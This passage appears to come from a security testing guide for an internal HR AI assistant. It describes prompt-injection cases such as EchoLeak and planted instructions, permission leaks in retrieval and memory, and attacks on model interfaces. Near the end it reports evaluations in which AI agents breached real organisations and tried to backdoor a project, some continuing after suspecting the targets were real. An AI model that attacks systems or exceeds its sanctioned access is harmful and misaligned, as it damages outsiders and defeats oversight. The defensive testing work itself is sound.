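| Chat only | Signs in as Aisha and asks about discipline | Only if a question retrieves the letter and the reply reveals it |
| Direct index query | Searches as Aisha with words from the letter and looks up the results on the drive | Yes, if the tester uses the drive's current access list |

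A tester who compared the results with the labels in the index would record a pass, because the letter is still labelled "all staff". The tester would also have to search for this particular letter, because a random sample of 500 files from a store of 50,000 has a 1% chance of including it.

It is easier to create the fault on purpose. The tester removes Aisha's permission for a test document and repeats her search until the document disappears. If the permission changes at 09:00 and the index next updates its access lists at 02:00 the next day, the document stays available for 17 hours. The company has to decide whether that delay is acceptable.

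OWASP wants testers to include caches, which keep recent results for reuse. The tester should therefore run the search once before removing the permission, so that the result is cached. It also makes sense to repeat the measurement after moving the file, after deleting it, and after removing Aisha from a group that can read it. An ingestion program can easily miss the last change because the file itself stays the same. The tester should try both a new conversation and one that already contains the passage.

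Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, measured an average gap of only 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's details and updating its vector. But they simulated an application that updates one after the other, so the figure does not apply to an index that updates once a night.

A deleted document can disappear from search results but remain in storage. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, through its normal interface. ChromaDB no longer returned the records, but all 500 vectors were still in its files. Using vectors from deleted records, the researchers recovered about a quarter of the people's names in a set of 98 Wikipedia biographies, but almost nothing from real intensive-care notes. Reading the vectors required direct access to the storage, which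 Aisha doesn't have but an administrator or someone with a stolen backup might. If Tom has a legal right to have the letter erased, a search that doesn't find it isn't enough evidence that the company has erased it.

### Measured leakage rates

Arceo and Narsing ran a controlled test of permission checks in retrieval. They created three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and made 300 searches in which one tenant looked for another's documents. Without a permission check, 98–100% of these searches returned forbidden text, compared with none when the check was on. They also made 90 attempts to obtain other tenants' data through prompt injection. Between 62% and 80% succeeded without the check and none with it. The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search.

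The high rate without a check was to be expected, because nothing in the system stopped those searches. The 0% rate with the check is more useful, but Arceo and Narsing tested their own system and assumed that a document's ownership label never changes after ingestion. That assumption doesn't hold for Tom's letter, so their result doesn't show that the system would have caught it.

Budigi and Sirigiri compared a filter in application code with one in the database. In 1,000 queries, the application filter leaked twice and the database filter never did. The two leaks came from bugs that the researchers had simulated, so a company can't use the 0.2% rate to estimate how often its own filter will fail.

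The survey also cites a 2026 study by Namboothiri in which systems that checked permissions only after fetching passages exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. This does not necessarily contradict Arceo and Narsing, who also filtered after the search in some tests but counted only what was left after filtering. A buyer who reads "0% leakage" needs to know whether the tester counted before or after filtering.

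Using a language model as the filter has worked less well. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89 for a model that enforced roles on retrieved documents, and states that this isn't yet good enough to deploy. According to the survey, a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94 on the same task.

Researchers almost always tested their own defences, and 108 of the 118 studies in the survey reported that the defence improved protection. Only 16 studies considered an attacker who was an authorized user, the obvious threat to an internal HR assistant.

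### What the assistant remembers

Some assistants also store notes from past conversations and retrieve them later, as they do with documents. These notes often have no source file, so there is no access list to compare them with. If Ruth mentions Tom's operation while planning cover for his absence, the assistant may save that detail and include it when Aisha asks who is away next week.

To test this, the tester tells the assistant an invented fact as Ruth, then starts a new conversation as Aisha and asks a question to which the fact is relevant. The fact should not appear in the text sent to the model. The tester then repeats the question as Ruth to confirm that the assistant saved the fact.

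Giving each user a separate memory would pass this test but lose information that people are entitled to. Sibo Liu proposes labelling each memory with the people present when the assistant recorded it. If A is that group and V is the group in the current conversation, the memory may enter the prompt only if

V ⊆ A

A plan that Dana and Ruth discussed is then available to either of them alone, but not when Tom is present. If the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public memories. The label on a summary of several memories names only the people common to all of them. For example, if the assistant combines a note from Dana and Ruth with one from Ruth and Sam, only Ruth may see the result. A tester should check summaries in particular, since an assistant that labels its original notes correctly may still fail to label summaries of them.

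Liu tested the rule on 10,000 computer-generated conversation histories. None of the 200,000 prompts produced with the rule contained a forbidden memory, compared with 82% of those produced without it. The rule also helped the assistant find permitted memories, because forbidden ones no longer took up places in the results. The guarantee depends on the software identifying everyone correctly. Liu also designed the rule for a personal assistant whose owner may see everything. A company's HR assistant has no such owner, but the same comparison would work.

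Memory can also mislead an assistant about what someone has authorized. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) examined 30 cases in which an agent's memory wrongly recorded an authorization. The wrong records had passed a filter that kept only those based on messages from people entitled to give permission. The agents took unauthorized actions in 58 of 60 trials, compared with none of 60 when the memory was accurate. The study included only cases where the memory was already wrong, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. If Dana approves one day off for Tom and the assistant records this as approval of his August leave, the leave tool should still check the HR database for the approval.

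### EchoLeak and the limits of role tests

In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) describes it as an injection flaw that let an unauthorized attacker obtain information over a network. The attack required no account and no user interaction. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. A CISA assessment three days after publication listed no known exploitation.

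The record doesn't explain how the attack worked. Intruder, a security vendor, reproduces a social media post about it on its tracking page, *CVE-2025-32711*. According to the post, the harmful text sat in an unread email until the user asked a routine question and retrieval added the email to the model's input. The post is a weak source, but its account fits the record if asking a routine question doesn't count as interaction. Intruder reports that Microsoft has addressed the flaw.

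On this account, the leak could happen without retrieval breaking any access rule. Users are allowed to read their own email, including messages from strangers, and their own confidential files. The leak became possible when a stranger's message and confidential files ended up in the same prompt.

The same could happen to Ruth if the company indexes an outsider's job application that contains hidden instructions, and her question about staffing retrieves it along with Tom's letter. She is allowed to read both documents, so every cell of the role test passes, but the access matrix has no column for where a document's contents may go afterwards. Arceo and Narsing's perfect score against prompt injection doesn't cover this case either, because their attacks tried to reach another tenant's documents, whereas here the secret is in a document Ruth is allowed to read.

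To test for this, the tester plants a harmless instruction in an outside document and an invented fact in a confidential one, using documents that Ruth can read. The tester then asks ordinary questions as Ruth and watches every route by which text can leave, including links, images that the browser loads and tool calls. OWASP advises against planting the instruction only in a document that is sure to rank first, because search systems sometimes return unexpected passages. The company can reduce the risk by never searching outside and confidential documents together, but Ruth could then no longer ask the assistant to compare an applicant's claims with the company's records.

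## Testing the interfaces behind the model

Employees use the HR assistant through the chat window, but somebody at the company writes the model's standing instructions, loads documents, reads the logs and pays the bill through model-side interfaces. These are the programming interfaces that serve, configure or supply data to the model. Employees never see them, but anyone who can send a request to one may be able to use it.

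### What each interface can expose

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, reviewed the documentation of 15 tools for running language models. They found 158 endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. Only 23 of these generate text or chat replies. Another 28 load, list, inspect or delete models, 19 handle files and 10 handle fine-tuning. A tester who examines only the chat therefore misses most of the endpoints.

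The table lists the main kinds of interface, with examples from the HR assistant.

| Interface | Normal use | What the wrong person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Sends a prompt to the model and returns the reply | Use the model at the company's expense, without the assistant's instructions or filters |
| System prompt and model configuration | Stores the standing instructions, the choice of model and its settings | Read the instructions, or change how the assistant answers everyone |
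| Fine-tuning | Takes training examples and produces a new version of the model | Download examples that contain personnel data, or train the model to give wrong answers |
| File and vector stores | Hold uploaded documents and the searchable passages made from them | Read disciplinary letters, or add a false leave policy |
| Usage logs | Record prompts, replies and costs | Read Ruth's conversations about Tom |
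| Evaluation | Runs test questions and stores the scores | Learn the assistant's known weaknesses, or alter a score so that a faulty version passes |
| Administration | Creates users, keys and spending limits | Create a key for themselves |

Logs are easy to overlook. If Ruth asks about a disciplinary letter, the log may contain the passages the search returned. An IT technician who can't open the letter on the shared drive could then read those passages in the log.

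### Who runs the model

When a provider hosts the model, its servers are usually out of scope, so the tester examines the company's account with that provider. The account may still contain most of the interfaces in the table, including files that someone uploaded for an experiment and forgot.

A company that hosts its own model has to set up the login and usage limits and install software updates itself. The tester can examine the whole server, and an ordinary network test may already have covered part of it.

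In either case, if the company fine-tunes the model on disciplinary letters, the model may repeat parts of them to anyone, because training doesn't carry over the letters' access lists. The Cloud Security Alliance article advises testers to examine the training data and the potential for leaks. One way to test for leaks is to put an invented fact in the training examples and later ask about it as Tom. If the model reveals the fact, the company should remove the confidential material and retrain the model. If it doesn't, other wordings of the question might still draw the fact out.

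### Model servers on the open internet

Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, has no built-in login. A standard installation accepts requests only from the same machine, but a container (a packaged copy of the software) set up with the official instructions also accepts requests from other machines.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet for Ollama servers every day for a year, except for three days when the scan failed. They found Ollama at 152,137 addresses in total, but at only 16,059 on the last day, in February 2026. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on just one day, and 10.3% appeared on 90 or more. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, a security vendor's research team, and the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 hosts over 293 days. Headlines based on such totals greatly exaggerate how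 many servers are open at once.

Few of the exposed servers seem to receive updates. For each of five published flaws, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses that were running a version older than the fix. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% of them had upgraded at the same address. The true rate may be higher, because a server that changed address during an upgrade would be counted as one server leaving and another appearing. An old version number doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw on that server.

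In a sample of 384 Ollama servers, Hou and colleagues found that 80% answered at least some requests without a login. The figure was 0.5% for Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often run on top of Ollama, so the choice of software seems to matter a great deal. They also report that 57% of the Ollama servers responded to requests to generate text and 28% to requests to delete a model. These figures for single operations need caution because Hou and colleagues obtained a version number from only 2% of the servers, while Xu and colleagues got one from 87–99% of theirs each day.

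SentinelLABS found that 48% of hosts advertise tool calling, which means only that the model can write a tool call. The scan doesn't show whether software was connected to carry out those calls, so it doesn't establish SentinelLABS's conclusion that these hosts can run code and reach other systems. None of the three studies shows how many of these servers belong to companies or hold sensitive data.

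An external network test should find a model server that is open to the internet. A server that is open only to the office network is easier to miss, because the tester may assume that staff are supposed to reach it. If an HR assistant uses the model on that server, an employee could send prompts directly to the model from a laptop without signing in to the assistant, and the assistant's log would not record them. The tester should therefore repeat the search from an ordinary employee's computer.

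### Calling each interface as the wrong user

The tester first lists the interfaces, using the documentation, the application's code, the provider account and the browser's requests, and then calls each one without a login and with the lowest role. For the HR assistant, it makes sense to test all three roles as well as no login, which gives 28 combinations across the seven kinds of interface. Users should be able to send the assistant messages and do nothing else, so the system should allow 3 combinations, one for each role, and deny the other 25.

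As in the role test, the tester also needs one permitted call to each interface for comparison. An administrator can make this call. If an interface can read, change and delete, the tester needs one permitted call for each operation.

Next, the tester tries another tenant's identifier. If a sister company shares the HR assistant's installation, for example, the tester signs in at one company and requests a file, a conversation and a log entry that belong to the other. This repeats the object-level check from the role test on new kinds of object.

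Praetorian, a testing firm, describes an internal assistant that failed this kind of test. When the tester supplied other people's account identifiers, the assistant returned summaries of their conversations, including personal information. The developers had built defences against revealing conversation history directly, but the software behind the assistant didn't check whose history it was fetching. Praetorian says prompt-injection tests would never have revealed the flaw unless someone also examined how the application connected to the model.

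The tester also checks whether the limits on the chat screen apply to the interface behind it. The HR assistant's chat page might cap messages at 2,000 characters and allow 50 an hour. If only the page enforces these caps, a program can avoid them by calling the interface directly. The tester therefore calls it directly to send a longer message, send 51 messages in an hour, request a more expensive model, and try to supply different standing instructions. To test the content filter, the tester sends the same harmless trigger phrase through the page and directly to the interface. If only the page blocks the phrase, direct calls bypass the filter.

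### Jack & Jill

CodeWall's *AI vs AI*, published in March 2026, reports a case in which the effects of several missing checks combined. CodeWall, a startup that sells automated attack testing, had its own AI agent attack Jack & Jill, a recruitment platform in London. Job seekers talk to a voice agent called Jack, while employers sign in separately and use an agent called Jill.

CodeWall says its agent combined four flaws. A tool for fetching web pages could also fetch internal documentation. A test mode that someone had left on let people sign in without proving they owned an email address. The platform assigned users to a company by their email domain without verifying that they worked there. The interface that granted administrator rights accepted any signed-in user, including a job seeker. Together, these flaws gave the agent administrator access to a company account, where it could read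 a contract and edit job posts.

According to CodeWall, only someone already associated with a company could exploit the missing role check. A tester who made one call from an ordinary job seeker's account might therefore have seen it fail and recorded a pass. Reading the code behind the interface can also help, as can repeating failed calls after finding another flaw.

The agent also connected to Jack's voice service, which CodeWall says issued connection credentials without a login. Over 28 rounds of conversation, Jack reportedly refused to reveal its instructions or step outside its role. This is limited evidence that the guardrails work, because the agent tried to break the rules only in the last rounds, after ordinary career talk. The guardrails also couldn't have stopped the takeover, because those requests didn't go through the voice agent. A company that commissioned only the conversation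 test would have got a good result and missed the route to the takeover.

All of this comes from CodeWall, and The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* notes that nobody had published independent verification. CodeWall demonstrated the takeover on its own company's account and inferred that it would work on any other. It also says the agent chained the flaws "within an hour", but its timeline starts on 28 February and lists the full chain as confirmed on 5 March. Jack & Jill reportedly fixed the problem within an hour of hearing about it.

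### Keys and cloud credentials

The HR assistant's application needs a key that lets it send prompts. The same key shouldn't let anyone download stored files, start fine-tuning or create more keys, so the tester tries to do each of these with it. The tester also looks for the key in the web page's code, the company's code repositories and the logs, where developers sometimes leave keys by accident.

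The company should then replace the key while the tester watches. The old key should stop working and the assistant should carry on with the new one. If nobody at the company knows how to do this, a leaked key could stay valid for months.

A spending limit needs its own test, because some limits stop the service and others only send an email. If a thief uses the key to spend $500 an hour and nobody reads Friday evening's warning for 60 hours, the bill grows by $30,000. A hard limit prevents this but also lets one employee shut down the assistant for everyone by using up the budget, so the company needs per-user limits too.

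A key can also bring other access with it. According to Security MEA's *BeyondTrust Data Shows 466.7% Growth in Enterprise AI Agents*, the security vendor BeyondTrust found that creating a long-term key for Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, can automatically create a cloud user with overly broad permissions. The tester should list what the company's cloud account contained before and after someone created the key.

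Agents that run code may be able to reach cloud credentials. In September 2026, BeyondTrust reported a flaw in Amazon's software kit for building agents. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) explains that the kit let an agent install extra software by name, and a specially written name could make the kit run commands in the sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain the agent's code. Those commands could obtain a cloud role's temporary credentials, but only if the customer had attached the role to that sandbox.

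Amazon's cloud division, AWS, confirmed the flaw in a July bulletin. *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) credits BeyondTrust and states that an authenticated user might run arbitrary commands inside the sandbox. It doesn't mention the credentials, so that part rests on BeyondTrust's account. It advises customers who can't update to stop passing model-written text to the installation function. Smith reports that BeyondTrust's researcher got around a fix AWS had shipped in April, and that the July fix dealt with the problem. Testers checking a fix should therefore try variations of the original input as well as the input itself.

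If the company added the absence-charting tool mentioned earlier, the tester would run a harmless program in the tool's sandbox and list the cloud permissions available there. Those permissions should allow access only to the absence totals.

### Using the model and changing it

Every employee may use the HR assistant, but very few people should be able to change it. Someone who rewrites its standing instructions affects every later conversation, including those of HR officers. The tester signs in with each of the three roles and tries to save a harmless change to these instructions, such as an extra full stop. Every attempt should fail. When an administrator makes a permitted change, the system should record who made it.

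The tester also checks the account that the chat software uses to connect to its database. The software needs to read the standing instructions but not write them. If its account can also write them, a flaw anywhere in the chat software may let an outsider change the instructions.

In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, CodeWall says it found this weakness in Lilli, the consulting firm's internal AI platform. It reports that Lilli's public documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which worked without a login. One of the 22 let the agent pass commands to the database, which CodeWall claims gave access to 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files. The same database held Lilli's standing instructions. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them without anyone noticing, but it doesn't report changing any itself.

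McKinsey acknowledged the flaws and fixed them but disputes the extent of the access. D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* relays the company's statement to the news site The Register that an outside forensic investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data or clients' confidential information.

In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian (2026) finds the flaw credible but the claimed scale unproven. Kiledjian distinguishes between data that an attacker could reach, data that the agent accessed and data that it copied out. CodeWall mostly describes reachable data, while McKinsey's statement concerns access, so both could be true. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and its totals may count rows in the database rather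 than records that the agent read. Kiledjian adds that a changed instruction might well leave a trace, depending on how the company logs its database.

McKinsey's statement is also narrower than a general denial. CodeWall says its agent saw an employee identifier and read employees' search histories, neither of which necessarily includes client data.

A tester should report separately how many records were reachable, how many were opened and how many were copied. For the HR assistant, the finding might state that Aisha's session could reach 800 personnel records, that the tester opened two invented ones to confirm it, and that the tester copied none. The company needs these numbers to tell whether it has a data breach to report as well as a flaw to fix.

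### Are most serious flaws ordinary ones?

Many testers believe that the most serious flaws in AI products are ordinary authorization flaws. Jack & Jill is a clear example. Lilli is a less clear one, because it combined missing logins with a database flaw that was common long before chatbots. Kiledjian and D'Angelo both call Lilli a conventional application failure. In The Stack, a trade publication, the security director Rajat Rai agrees about the cause but points out that writable instructions let an attacker change how the assistant answers everyone.

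SRLabs, a consultancy, says on its service page *AI Security* that the easiest way into the AI systems it has tested was an ordinary weakness, such as a leftover debugging interface or an account with too many permissions. The page gives no numbers, and SRLabs sells such tests. It also examines configuration and identity before the model, so it may find those problems first.

TechIntelPro's *Terra Security Uncovers Exploitable Flaws in AI Apps* (2026), a press release from a company that sells AI-driven security testing, describes flaws "unique to AI systems". But its list includes broken authorization, data exposed across tenants and cross-site scripting, a web flaw that dates from the 1990s.

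Security Magazine's *AI Applications Contain Security Vulnerabilities, According to Report* (2026) reports that the testing firm BreachLock found prompt injection in 28% of the AI applications it tested. In those tests, prompt injection was both the most common flaw and the one with the greatest impact. This is the best evidence against the claim. However, every application had at least one flaw from OWASP's list of language-model risks, so the other 72% had only flaws of other kinds. These may include ordinary access failures, because the list also covers the disclosure of sensitive information.

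BreachLock also reports that broken access control makes up 27% of serious findings in web applications. The two percentages aren't comparable, because one is a share of AI applications and the other is a share of serious findings in web applications. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that 32% of the firm's findings in AI products were high-risk, compared with 12% of all its findings. These figures don't show whether the high-risk findings in AI products were ordinary flaws or specific to AI. Cobalt and BreachLock both sell penetration tests, and their clients aren't a random sample of companies.

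Many serious cases may not fit either category. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities*, from another testing firm, argues that prompt injection becomes serious mainly when an attacker combines it with a second flaw. If injected text makes the HR assistant change Tom's salary through an account with too many permissions, one tester could file the finding under prompt injection and another under authorization. EchoLeak is evidence against the stronger claim that prompt injection is serious only when combined with a second flaw, because, on the account given earlier, the attack needed no broken access rule.

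The published figures don't show that ordinary flaws dominate. To find out whether they do, a firm would have to run both kinds of test on the same products and publish the causes of every serious finding. It still makes practical sense to test the interfaces first, because the 25 forbidden calls in the HR assistant's list take perhaps a day to test and each has one right answer.

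## Scope, permission and containment for the follow-on test

The tests of roles, tools, documents and interfaces can run as one engagement. Before it begins, the company and the tester must agree on what it covers and get permission from everyone whose systems it touches. They must also make sure the assistant can't affect anything real if it does something unexpected.

### Four layers and the HR assistant's scope

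OWASP divides a penetration test of an agent into four layers. In the reasoning layer, the tester tries to mislead the model or change its goal. The tool execution layer covers forbidden calls and altered parameters. The infrastructure layer covers gateways, keys and logs, including whether the agent can suppress or change its own log during an attack. The last layer is communication between agents, where the tester alters messages or makes one agent pose as another.

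The table applies these layers to the HR assistant.

| Layer | What the follow-on test covers | What the network test already contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Requests in the chat as each role, and instructions planted in test documents | Nothing |
| Tool execution | Direct calls for all 36 cells, visible tools, and sequences of permitted calls | Evidence that only the application server can reach the HR database |
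| Infrastructure | The gateway, keys, logs and model-side interfaces, and the connections that the servers can make to the outside | Open ports, software versions and segmentation |
| Communication between agents | Nothing yet, because the assistant has no sub-agents | Nothing |

A result from the network test carries over only if the same machines and firewall rules are still in use. If the company added a gateway server after that test, the follow-on tester has to scan it. The first tester probably ran the segmentation test from the office network. The follow-on tester should repeat it from the machine that carries out tool calls, because injected text takes effect there, and check what that machine can reach, including on the internet.

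The four layers don't include document search. OWASP covers it in a separate model that runs from loading the files to displaying the answer. A company that copied only the four headings into its contract might therefore leave the disciplinary letters out of the test. The HR assistant's scope needs another six-cell line for the document store.

OWASP also wants the parties to agree on minimum coverage in advance, including the depth of testing and the number of attack inputs, and it counts gaps in coverage as findings. The scope for the HR assistant could commit the tester to 70 direct checks: 36 for the tools, 6 for the documents and 28 for the model-side interfaces. It could also list what the tester won't examine, such as the model provider's servers. If the company later adds sub-agents, readers of the report can see that nobody has tested them.

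### What the tester needs

Three logins were enough for the 36 cells, but the follow-on test needs two accounts for each role. Tom, Aisha, Ruth and Sam already cover two of the roles, so the test only needs one more account, for a second manager alongside Dana. Conversations, uploaded files and stored memories belong to individual users, so the tester has to create an item as Tom before trying to open it as Aisha.

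Someone responsible for the rules, such as the head of HR, should approve the access matrix before the test starts, so that developers don't have to settle unclear entries during the test.

The tester also needs the tool inventory, which should include every non-human identity. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, lists execution roles, API keys, service accounts, delegation tokens and the trust between services. He also recommends mapping where data flows and how the system fails. For the HR assistant, the map should show what happens to a salary after the tool changes it. If a nightly payroll export picks up the new figure, a test change could cause a real payment.

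The personnel records should be synthetic, each with a different value. If Tom's test salary is 41,370 and that number appears in Aisha's chat, the tester can be fairly sure that it came from Tom's record and wasn't made up by the model. The tester needs read access to the application, gateway and database logs, and the clocks on all three should agree. Otherwise it is hard to match a tool call to the question that caused it.

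OWASP tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. The company should save a copy of all of these on the first day and stop anyone from changing them until the test ends. If a developer rewrote the standing instructions during the test, the tester would have results for two different assistants.

### Normal requests, then direct calls, then the chat

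The tester first confirms that normal requests work, then sends forbidden calls directly to the enforcement points, and finally tests through the model. Normal behaviour comes first because, according to OWASP, a tester without a baseline can't distinguish a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

The order helps the tester find the cause of a failure. Suppose Aisha asks for Tom's record.

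| Normal request | Direct forbidden call | Same request in the chat | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not yet tested | Not yet tested | The tool, the account or the test setup is broken, so a refusal would prove nothing |
| Works | Refused | Refused | No fault found |
| Works | Refused | Tom's data appears | The data arrived by another route or under another account |
| Works | Succeeds | Refused | The code has no working check, and only the model or a filter blocks the request |
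| Works | Succeeds | Tom's data appears | The code has no working check, and the model doesn't block the request either |

The third row takes the most investigation. The tester looks in the gateway's log for a tool call made when Aisha asked her question. If there is one, the tester checks which account it used, because the chat may connect with more permissions than Aisha's own session has. If there isn't, the tester searches the text that the application sent to the model, since the record may have come from a document, a stored memory or an earlier conversation. A tester who had started with the chat would know that the assistant had leaked something, but not where it came from.

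Direct calls also show how dangerous the chat tests could be. If the salary tool accepts a change from any account, the tester should know that before giving a model hostile instructions and access to the tool. The company can then fix the code first and avoid repeating the chat tests after the repair.

Testing through the model comes last, so it may run out of time. The contract should reserve days for it, because OWASP warns that an assistant that refuses a single hostile message may still comply over a long conversation. The tester also has to restore the records between stages to avoid mistaking a salary changed by a direct call for a failure in the chat.

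### Who can authorise the test

The company can authorise tests of what it controls, including the assistant's code, the gateway, the document index and the HR database. A named person should sign the authorisation. At GSA, the official who accepts a system's security risk must specifically authorise each test by an outside party, and a security manager must supervise it. GSA also requires that testers have no conflict of interest involving the system's development, operation or management. By that standard, the firm that built the HR assistant couldn't test it.

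The company's signature doesn't cover machines that belong to someone else.

| System | Who must agree | What to settle in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, gateway, index and HR database | The company | Dates, accounts, permitted changes and who can stop the test |
| Hosted model | The model provider | Whether the company may send hostile prompts through its own account, and how many |
| Cloud platform | The cloud provider | Which services customers may test, and limits on load |
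| Connected service, such as payroll | The service's operator | Whether a separate test version exists, and whom to call if something goes wrong |

Each provider can set its own testing rules and change them, so the company should check the current policy for every service in the scope and attach a dated copy to the agreement. GSA, for example, advises against putting any part of Amazon Web Services under heavy load in a stress test without Amazon's prior approval. A policy that lets customers test their own applications may still forbid prompts that try to defeat the model's safeguards. If the policy doesn't clearly cover the planned test, the company should ask the provider.

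Much of the HR test is unlikely to trigger the model provider's abuse controls. Direct calls to the salary tool never reach the provider, and a question from Aisha about Tom's leave is an ordinary prompt. Tests with planted instructions are more likely to trigger the controls. If the provider suspended the company's account, the assistant would stop working for everyone, so it makes sense to run these tests under a separate account with the provider's knowledge.

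The written rules of engagement should also set limits on the tester. One testing team, writing on Mondaq, a site that republishes professional firms' articles, says it starts by mapping the test accounts, the data it may access, prohibited actions, stop conditions and the process for urgent findings. In one engagement, the team got an agent to write a plan for attacking its own environment but didn't carry the plan out, because the finding was that the agent would write it. The HR assistant's rules could similarly require the tester to stop and report after one forbidden salary change on an invented record, since changing 50 more would add little to the finding.

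### Evaluations that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI developers and a government institute found that agents under test had acted against outsiders. These incidents show what can happen when an agent has working tools and a route to the internet. They happened in capability tests, which measure how well a model can break into systems, rather than in role tests, so they don't show how often an HR assistant would give a user someone else's record.

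On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models were working on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into simulated systems to find hidden information. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

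Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them. That is about one run in 23,500 overall, but the risk for a connected agent would depend on how many of the runs had an open route.

The prompts had described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data belonging to a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model eventually recognised that the system was probably real but continued. In another incident, an internal research model stopped after reaching the same conclusion. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

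The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave its agents internet access. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI ran one evaluation 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a person reviewing the code caught it.

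According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), AISI says that the 19 breaches weren't independent, because most belonged to a few related chains of behaviour by one agent. AISI had also switched off the providers' cyber filters, and it doesn't present 17 against two as a comparison between the models. Nothing escaped AISI's sandbox, but the sandbox didn't protect outsiders, because the agents used the internet connection that AISI had given them.

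Anthropic called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. Follow-up work at AISI gives more reason to think the models' alignment contributed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results.

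Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in a simulated replication of a Mythos 5 incident. They took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at what Anthropic calls "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

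For someone preparing a test, it doesn't matter much which explanation is right. Telling the model in the prompt that it had no internet access didn't block the open route to the internet, and Anthropic couldn't rely on the model to stop once it noticed that a target was probably real.

### Containing the HR test

Three months later, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The agencies recommend least privilege, instructions that state the task's limits, a strict list of permitted network destinations, a monitored gateway for all other necessary traffic, and a fast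 way to stop an agent.

In the HR test, the machine that runs the tools should be able to reach only the model provider, the gateway and the test database. Before sending the first hostile prompt, the tester tries to connect from that machine to an outside address that the company controls. The attempt should fail and appear in the log. A check like this takes a minute and might have revealed the open route in Anthropic's evaluations.

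A list of permitted destinations may not be enough if an agent can send data to a permitted site as well as read from it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls. If the HR assistant has an email tool, the company should replace it during the test with one that delivers every message to a test mailbox. The company should also turn off the payroll export. Invented people and companies need names and email domains that don't belong to real people or companies.

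Penetration tests conventionally run against production systems, and GSA has required this since 2012 so that the results reflect the real risks. But a test in production would put real salaries within reach of the HR assistant. A copy with invented records is safer, but its settings may differ from the original's without anyone noticing. For example, its service account might have fewer permissions. The tester should therefore compare the two configurations, then repeat a few read-only deny cases in production, using test accounts and invented records.

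The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure. One of AISI's agents left account credentials behind, and agents in later runs found and reused them. In the HR test, a memory or uploaded document from one run could likewise affect answers in the next, so the tester should clear both between runs unless the test is about memory.

Someone also has to be able to stop the test quickly. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the alert, but by then one agent had spent 34 hours on its attempt. If the HR assistant can change a salary every four seconds, it could change all 800 in 53 minutes. An automatic limit, such as five salary changes in a run, would stop it sooner than a person watching a screen.

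Switching off one machine may not stop an agent that is connected to several tools and services. Participants in a NIST workshop in May discussed this problem and wanted more work on containment by withdrawing authorisation and credentials, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update to its incident guidelines as future work. Until that update is published, the company can follow Saul's advice and decide in advance what it can isolate without breaking production. For the HR assistant, the easiest step is probably to revoke the credential that the gateway uses, which stops all four tools but leaves the HR database available to staff.

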